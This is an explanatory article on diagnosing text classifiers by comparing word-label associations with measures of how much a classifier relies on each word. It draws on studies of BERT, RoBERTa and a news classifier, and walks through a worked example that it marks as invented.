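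Reliance scores did not always work either. When Ebert and colleagues replaced the length of the gradient with integrated gradients, precision fell to 0.13 and recall to 0.16, about the same as for PMI. The number of words kept per review and the number of clusters mattered much less. Keeping every word's gradient instead of the top five gave a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.52, and using 20 clusters instead of five gave 0.98 and 0.47.

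Most reviews that contained a rating but fell in other clusters had at most one digit among their five most salient words. The classifier may have relied on other words in these reviews, or the gradients may not have reflected its use of the rating. Clustering can't show which is true. In the earlier experiment, changing "7/10" to "4/10" reversed a prediction, which is better evidence that a rating affects the output.

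Ebert and colleagues had first checked the method on a BERT classifier trained with planted pairs of tokens, as in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. Clustering by gradient put all 227 relevant test sentences in one cluster, with no other sentences in it. Clustering by PMI put 226 of them in one cluster, but they made up only 22% of that cluster.

They also found that more than 1% of the Wikipedia test comments were automatic messages beginning with "redirect talk:", which BERT seemed to treat as a strong sign that a comment was not toxic. The gradients grouped these messages together, but PMI did not associate either word with the non-toxic class. No word can have a high PMI with that class in this dataset, because about 90% of the comments are non-toxic. Even a word that never appears in a toxic comment has a PMI of only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 with the non-toxic class.

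PMI did almost as well as gradients at explaining individual errors. Ebert and colleagues looked at 200 misclassified comments and judged 28 of the errors surprising, such as the prediction that "dogs pee more than they poo" is toxic. For each of these 28 comments, they retrieved the most similar training comments with the predicted label, to see whether a shared word explained the error. They found a convincing reason in 22 cases using gradients to measure similarity and in 20 using PMI. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that the difference may not be significant.

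### Associations that editing does not confirm

The experiments so far start from words the classifier might use and look for an effect. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava) also reports which associations in the data had no confirmed effect. It covers BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI but draws on many kinds of text.

A language model proposed surface patterns from unlabeled examples and wrote each one as a short piece of code that tests whether a text contains it. Statistical tests on 5,000 examples narrowed the 625 proposals to ten patterns associated with a label. The measure of association was the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Some patterns are sets of words, while others concern the length of the hypothesis or how many words it shares with the premise.

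The next test used predicted labels. For a pattern associated with contradiction, for example, Ravuru and Srivastava took the examples that were not contradictions and checked whether the classifier wrongly predicted contradiction more often when the pattern was present. All ten patterns passed this test for both classifiers.

To measure reliance on a pattern, they had GPT-4o remove it from examples without changing the correct label. Another language model checked that the label still applied, and a manual audit found that it did in 94 of 100 accepted edits. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of its label by more than three points on average and the drop was statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and the result was the same in each of three training runs.

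RoBERTa therefore predicted contradiction too often for texts with any of four patterns that it was not shown to use. These texts may contain other cues that RoBERTa does use, as with "Spielberg" and "masterpiece".

Four of the ten patterns show how little the odds ratio had to do with the size of the effect:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall after removal (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
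|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | no | no |
| A wider set of opposed absolute words | contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| A negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | yes | yes |

The falls appear to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's effects were below three points for the patterns that only BERT used. Spearman's rank correlation between the odds ratio and the fall is −0.30 over all ten patterns. Ten patterns are too few to show that the relation is negative, but the odds ratio clearly did not predict which patterns BERT depended on most.

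Ravuru and Srivastava present the pattern with the highest odds ratio as an example of a strong association that neither classifier exploits. This is doubtful for BERT, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that count as used (6.8 and 6.7 points). The pattern seems to have failed only the significance test, probably because it occurs in 1% of contradictions, or about 17 of the 5,000 examples. The three patterns that BERT used and RoBERTa did not are better evidence that a classifier can leave an association unused, because their measured effects on RoBERTa were small.

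In film reviews, the same method found no patterns that BERT used. The candidate patterns were groups of sentiment words such as "terrible" or "excellent", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Eight of the ten IMDb patterns occurred often enough to test, and removing them changed BERT's probability by only 0.7 points on average. For five patterns in a collection of shorter sentences, the average was 0.3 points. These results come from a single training run.

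*UNMASK* takes this to mean that BERT has learned to ignore surface associations with sentiment. But the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so GPT-4o would usually have had to replace "terrible" with something equally negative, such as "awful". A classifier that responds strongly to both words would hardly change its output. In Ebert and colleagues' experiment, "terrible" and "horrible" were the most salient words in a cluster containing 71% of the reviews that BERT classified as negative. The two findings are compatible if BERT uses such words but doesn't need any particular one.

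This happens because the edits test for undesirable reliance, where a classifier's output changes although the correct label stays the same. To find out whether the classifier uses "terrible" at all, a developer should instead delete the word or replace it with a neutral one.

### Two reliance rankings for one news classifier

Reliance scores can also disagree with each other even when it is clear how the classifier works. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) trained a logistic regression to separate reliable from unreliable news, using single words and two- or three-word phrases as features, and ranked the features by the size of their weights and by SHAP. Both rankings describe the classifier, so this does not compare a data-based ranking with a model-based one, although the weights also reflect associations with the labels.

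The articles come from NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million articles from 260 outlets. Each article has the reliability label of its outlet, so a classifier can do well by recognising the outlet. To test for this, Bašić and colleagues compared a random split of the articles with one in which no outlet appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy was 84% on the random split and 74% on the split by outlet. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. Both classifiers had evidently learned something about particular outlets.

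The logistic regression's weights point to the same problem. The 50 features with the largest weights included "tass" (3rd), "ap" (7th), "natural news" (9th), "breitbart" (30th) and "cnn" (43rd). Of these, only "tass" (30th) was in the top 50 of the SHAP ranking, which averages each feature's absolute attribution over the dataset. Only 18 features were in both top-50 lists. Most of the features that were only in the SHAP list were function words or phrases made of them, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight.

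Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP might not be suitable for text. Much of the disagreement, however, follows from what the two scores measure. Since a feature's interventional SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, the global score is

average absolute SHAP value = |weight| × average distance of the feature from its mean

For a word coded as present or absent, the average distance is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of articles that contain it. The word's score is its weight times this distance. Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 5 and appears in 1% of articles, while a function word has a weight of 0.3 and appears in half of them. The name scores 5 × 0.0198 = 0.10 and the function word scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The function word ranks higher because its small effect applies to many more articles than the name's large one.

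By the same formula, a word with a positive weight gets a negative SHAP value in any article that uses it less than average. This explains a result that Bašić and colleagues consider impossible. In several cases, the same word contributed most towards "reliable" in one article and most towards "unreliable" in another, although a linear model gives each word a single weight. The change of sign isn't evidence of estimation errors, though their software may also have made some.

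Their practical warning still holds, because someone who audited this classifier with only the averaged SHAP list would have found one outlet name among many function words and could easily have missed that the classifier recognises outlets. Averaging each word's attributions only over the articles that contain it would move the outlet names up the list, but it would also favour rare words.

They could not make the same comparison for DistilBERT, which has no single weight per word and for which SHAP took too long to compute over the whole dataset. They inspected several dozen individual explanations instead. Function words were prominent in these explanations too, and in one article 10 of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. Without known weights, it is hard to tell whether DistilBERT used the punctuation or SHAP overstated its importance.

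*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes an experiment that could help separate these explanations. It trains classifiers on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, where neither a token's type nor its position carries any information about the class. A ranking based on the labels should therefore favour punctuation only by chance. If an attribution method favours punctuation consistently across training runs and datasets, the preference can't have come from the labels.

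## How to diagnose a classifier from agreement and disagreement

A developer who makes a data-based ranking and a reliance ranking from the same test set gets two scores for every word. Each score can be high or low, so there are four combinations, most of which have more than one explanation. A high score is one far from zero in either direction, so a word that mostly appears in negative reviews also counts.

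| Label association | Reliance | Possible explanations | Test to separate them | A gap between predicted and true labels suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A legitimate cue, or a learned shortcut | Documents in which the word and the label disagree | The classifier gives the word the wrong weight |
| High | Low | An artifact the classifier ignored, or a cue it missed | Documents that contain the word without its usual companions | The classifier missed a useful cue |
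| Low | High | Outside knowledge, a combination of words, or attribution error | Inserting the word, then sorting its documents by neighbouring words | Outside knowledge doesn't fit these labels |
| Low | Low | No evidence of a problem with this word alone | None for the word alone | Something else in those documents causes errors |

The last column gives the predicted-label score. The difference between this score and the data-based score shows where the net errors fall but not which word caused them, so it is most useful for deciding which explanation to test first.

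Some words are strongly associated with a label in the data, and the classifier also relies on them heavily. "Excellent" is one example, and so is an actor's name that happens to appear mostly in positive training reviews. To test such a word, the developer needs negative reviews that contain it, and may have to write some. If the classifier calls these positive more often than similar negative reviews without the word, it relies on the word too much. Whether that makes the word a shortcut depends on what the task is, which researchers dispute. If the word is a legitimate cue and there are few such errors, the classifier needs no repair.

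To fix a shortcut, the developer can rebalance the data and retrain. *UNMASK* did this with the CivilComments news comments, grouping them by whether they contained a suspect pattern and whether they were toxic. Retraining only BERT's final layer on equal numbers from each group raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and identity group from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Groups based on the ten words with the highest PMI raised the worst-case accuracy to only 64.8%. A better list of suspect patterns doesn't guarantee a better repair, though, because the PMI words did better (69.3% against 66.0%) under another method, which discounts whatever a simple model can predict from the patterns.

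**High association, low reliance.** The classifier may have ignored the word because other words carry the same information. If it does well on documents without those other words, nothing is wrong with the classifier. If it does badly on them, it has failed to learn a useful cue, and more examples or a weaker penalty on large weights might help. An ignored artifact is still worth removing from the data because another classifier may use it, as BERT used three patterns that RoBERTa did not.

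Retraining to remove an association that the classifier doesn't use probably won't achieve much. When *UNMASK* rebalanced IMDb reviews by sentiment-word patterns that had no confirmed effect on BERT, accuracy went from 92.1% to 91.9%. But the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so this result can't rule out a change in accuracy on reviews from other sources.

**Low association, high reliance.** An insertion test can show whether the reliance is real. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a BERT classifier that correctly called an Amazon review negative, but LIME's top words included "back", "anything" and "through". Deleting some of the top words changed the prediction to positive, even though "too slow" and "give up" were still there. Inserting "back", "anything" and "through"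 into a positive review changed its prediction to negative, so the effect was not just an error by LIME. The test doesn't show which of the three words mattered most, and only a count of the labels would show whether they belong in this row of the table.

If a word pushes predictions the same way in many documents, outside knowledge is a likely explanation. The developer should also check the training labels, because the association may exist there but not in the test set. If the direction changes with the neighbouring words, the classifier probably uses the word in combination with them. Labelled examples or clearer instructions can correct outside knowledge that doesn't fit the task, while a useful combination needs no correction.

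If insertion and deletion have no effect, the attribution method is the most likely source of the problem. The developer can test the method on a classifier trained on random sequences of tokens, as in *Explanation Bias is a Product*.

When a word has **low association and low reliance**, the developer has no reason to change anything because of it. But an average near zero can also come from opposite effects that cancel out, as with "not".

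### Diagnosing "Spielberg" and "not"

In the film corpus, the classifier predicted positive for all 20 reviews that mention "Spielberg", including four negative ones. Its predicted positive rate for these reviews is 20 points higher than the actual rate, with a bootstrap interval of about 5 to 40 points. The corpus and all the test results that follow are invented.

The developer first reads the four misclassified reviews. Suppose three of them praise Spielberg's earlier films before criticising the new one. The classifier may have responded to his name or to the praise, and the developer can't tell which from reading the reviews.

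The 500 reviews predicted to be negative don't mention Spielberg, so the developer adds "directed by Spielberg" to each of them. As a control, they add a made-up director's name to another copy of each review. Suppose the average probability of positive rises from 0.10 to 0.35 with "Spielberg" and to 0.12 with the made-up name. The difference between the two results, 0.23, is a fair estimate of the name's effect, since both versions add the same number of words.

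Suppose also that "Spielberg" changes 60 of the 500 predictions to positive, or 12%. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses the same measure for signals planted in images. It counts a classifier as dependent on a signal if adding the signal changes more than 85% of predictions, and as normal if it changes fewer than 10%. This classifier falls between those thresholds. It responds to the name, but most negative reviews contain enough criticism to outweigh it.

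The developer then checks the intervals, and with 500 reviews and a typical spread in the results, the one for the name's effect might be 0.21 to 0.25. The interval for the share of "Spielberg" reviews that are truly positive is about 60% to 95%, because there are only 20 of them. A word's rarity makes its data-based score uncertain but doesn't limit the insertion test, so the developer can know quite precisely how the classifier treats a word even when the word's real association with the label is unclear.

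If the classifier is supposed to judge the reviewer's opinion, Spielberg's name is a shortcut. Adding training reviews that criticise his films would make the classifier rely on the name less. Masking all directors' names would also prevent it from relying on others that nobody has tested, but would remove any useful information the names carry. The developer could also do nothing, since Spielberg's name accounts for at most four errors in 1,000 reviews. That would be reasonable unless future reviews will mention him often, as they would on a website about his films.

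The word "not" needs a different test. Among reviews containing it, the classifier labeled 45 positive ones negative and 15 negative ones positive. The gap is −10 points, with an interval of about −15 to −5. Suppose 30 of the 45 misclassified positive reviews contain a phrase such as "not bad" or "do not miss it". These phrases might be common in all positive reviews with "not", so the developer also reads the 75 that the classifier got right. If only ten of those contain such a phrase, the classifier gets 30 of 40 positive reviews with these phrases wrong, compared with 15 of 80 without them.

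The developer replaces the whole phrase with one that means the same, such as "decent" for "not bad", because masking "not" would leave "bad" and may change the correct label. Suppose the average probability of positive in the 40 reviews rises from 0.35 to 0.70, with an interval for the rise of 0.26 to 0.44. Some of this rise could come from adding a word of praise. To check, the developer adds "decent" elsewhere in the same reviews and leaves "not bad" alone. If that raises the probability by only 0.10, most of the problem is how the classifier handles the phrase.

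Removing "not" would make the classifier worse, since even a perfect classifier needs it. If the classifier is linear and uses only single words, more data won't help, because "not" has the same weight before "bad" and "good". The developer has to add two-word phrases or choose another type of model. A neural network can represent how "not" combines with the next word, so more labelled reviews with phrases like "not bad" might be enough.

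A developer who checks every word this way will also find false alarms. Among 5,000 words with no real gap, about 250 would have a 95% interval that excludes zero by chance. *UNMASK* reduces such errors by keeping a pattern only if its association with the label appears in two separate sets of examples. The developer should likewise confirm the diagnosis and the repair on reviews that were not used to choose the word.

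### Whether people find faults with explanations

The procedure depends on a person noticing that a word looks wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested whether people can do this with attributions for single documents. Participants saw a text that two neural networks had labeled the same way, with the three words or phrases that mattered most to each network, and had to choose the more reasonable network. One network was clearly better, with an F1 of 0.90 against 0.81 on Amazon reviews and 0.94 against 0.85 on scientific abstracts.

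The study compared nine ways of choosing the words, two of them random. Across this task and two others, 367 people worked on the Amazon reviews and 121 graduates and postgraduate students worked on the abstracts. Scores ran from −1 for a confident wrong answer to 1 for a confident right one. On Amazon reviews, the best method scored 0.07 and random words scored 0.02, not a significant difference. People did somewhat better on abstracts that both networks had classified correctly, where two methods scored 0.24 and 0.22.

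In the second task, participants saw only the highlighted words and guessed the class the network had predicted. LIME scored about 0.7 on both datasets in this task, but close to zero at exposing the worse network. Its words made the predictions look justified but didn't help people see which network to distrust. Participants also tended to prefer the network with more highlighted text, although the amount of highlighting has nothing to do with a network's quality.

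Adebayo and colleagues asked whether it helps to know what to look for. They gave 200 people a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal. The researchers told one group about possible signals of this kind and did not tell the other. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The median ratings were:

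| Explanation | Not told, sound classifier | Not told, flawed classifier | Told, sound classifier | Told, flawed classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Effects of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who were not told about the signals never clearly rejected a flawed classifier. Attributions helped somewhat, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3, but a neutral rating would hardly stop a release. The only median below 3 came from people who knew about the signals and saw the effects of named concepts.

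Attributions also raised false alarms. In one test, researchers added a hospital tag to X-rays and measured how similar the attributions were to an image that highlighted only the tag. Similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that used the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting signals nobody has named in advance. It proposes a way to score the explanation methods, but this score doesn't measure whether a person looking at the explanations would notice the signal.

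Adebayo and colleagues used only images, but their results suggest a practical use for data-based rankings. If people find it hard to spot a shortcut they don't already know about, a list of words associated with the labels gives them candidates to test.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence that lists of words help. Participants edited hotel reviews to reduce a classifier's confidence in its judgement that each was genuine or fake, without changing the experience described. Each participant edited 20 training reviews with explanations and ten test reviews without them. When the classifier was a logistic regression, highlighting words by weight increased the average fall in confidence from 8.0 to 21.3 points during training. On the test reviews, confidence fell by an average of 8.9 points for participants who had seen the weights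 and 5.9 for those who had not.

With BERT, highlights from LIME and integrated gradients did not improve people's edits of the test reviews. Information from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did, and it included a global list of the linear model's highest-weighted words. This is good evidence for summarising a classifier with a single list, even if the list comes from a model that imitates it. But no explanation clearly helped people guess the classifier's predictions, so they had learned some useful words without learning how the classifier would combine them.

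People can also use words to repair a classifier. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) made a word cloud for each of 30 internal features of a neural network, showing the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers judged which class each cloud fitted, and the researchers disabled a feature if the majority's answer didn't match how the network used it. For a network that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, this removed about 14 features. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Gregg". F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same collection but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two subjects.

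The same procedure increased gender bias in a network that detected abusive language. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and these features remained active. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, bias fell on most measures, but F1 dropped by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another. People seem better at spotting a plainly irrelevant cue than at dealing with one mixed with a legitimate cue.

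*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were deceptive. Their decisions improved with LIME highlights, with similar examples, and even with randomly highlighted words, so better decisions don't show that the highlights revealed anything about the classifier. A user study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) had 1,150 participants, including 242 in an experiment on detecting bias in an image classifier. It found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation. The results probably differ because the first study asked people about the reviews and the second asked them about the classifier.

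In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked visual concepts in image classifiers as spurious. This is similar to crossing out suspicious entries in a word list, but the study had only six sessions, too few to estimate how often people choose correctly. None of these studies gave people a data-based and a model-based ranking side by side, so it is unknown whether the comparison itself helps.

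Tung and colleagues try to automate the judgement. Their software, TOKI, checks whether the words that contributed most to a correct prediction are related in meaning to the class. It matched human judgements of about 8,000 predictions much better than a rule based on the classifier's confidence, though that rule is a weak baseline. A check like this could flag "Spielberg" in the positive class, but it might also wrongly flag "not". It is more useful for choosing which predictions to read than for deciding what to repair.

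### Order, length and position

A ranking of single words can't explain why a classifier treats "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good" differently, because both sentences contain the same words. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their lists of salient words. The lists also can't show that a classifier responds to the length of a document or the position of a word.

These omissions are serious for some datasets. *UNMASK* looked for patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers to prompts. In one part of it, nine of the ten strongest patterns were not about words, and most concerned length or formatting. In the safety part, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. A word list would probably have revealed that pattern through words such as "sorry".

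The usual reply is that a word list is a first screen. It takes little time to make, and a developer can extend it, because PMI and the z-statistic work for any property that a document either has or lacks. The list can include "longer than 300 words", "contains a bulleted list" and "has 'not' in the last sentence" alongside words like "excellent". A developer can also extend the tests by moving a sentence from the end of a review to the beginning, to see whether its position matters, or by adding neutral sentences, to see whether length does. The expose step of Explabox, from National Police Lab AI, includes similar tests, which check how typos affect the classifier and whether it performs equally well for different groups of people.

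This reply is persuasive as long as nobody takes a list with no suspicious entries as proof that there are no problems. A developer still has to think of a property before counting it, and some properties, such as a writer's style, are hard to turn into a simple rule. In another part of RewardBench2, *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate patterns and found no significant association. The preferred answers there may share no surface pattern, or they may share one that none of the 95 rules could express.
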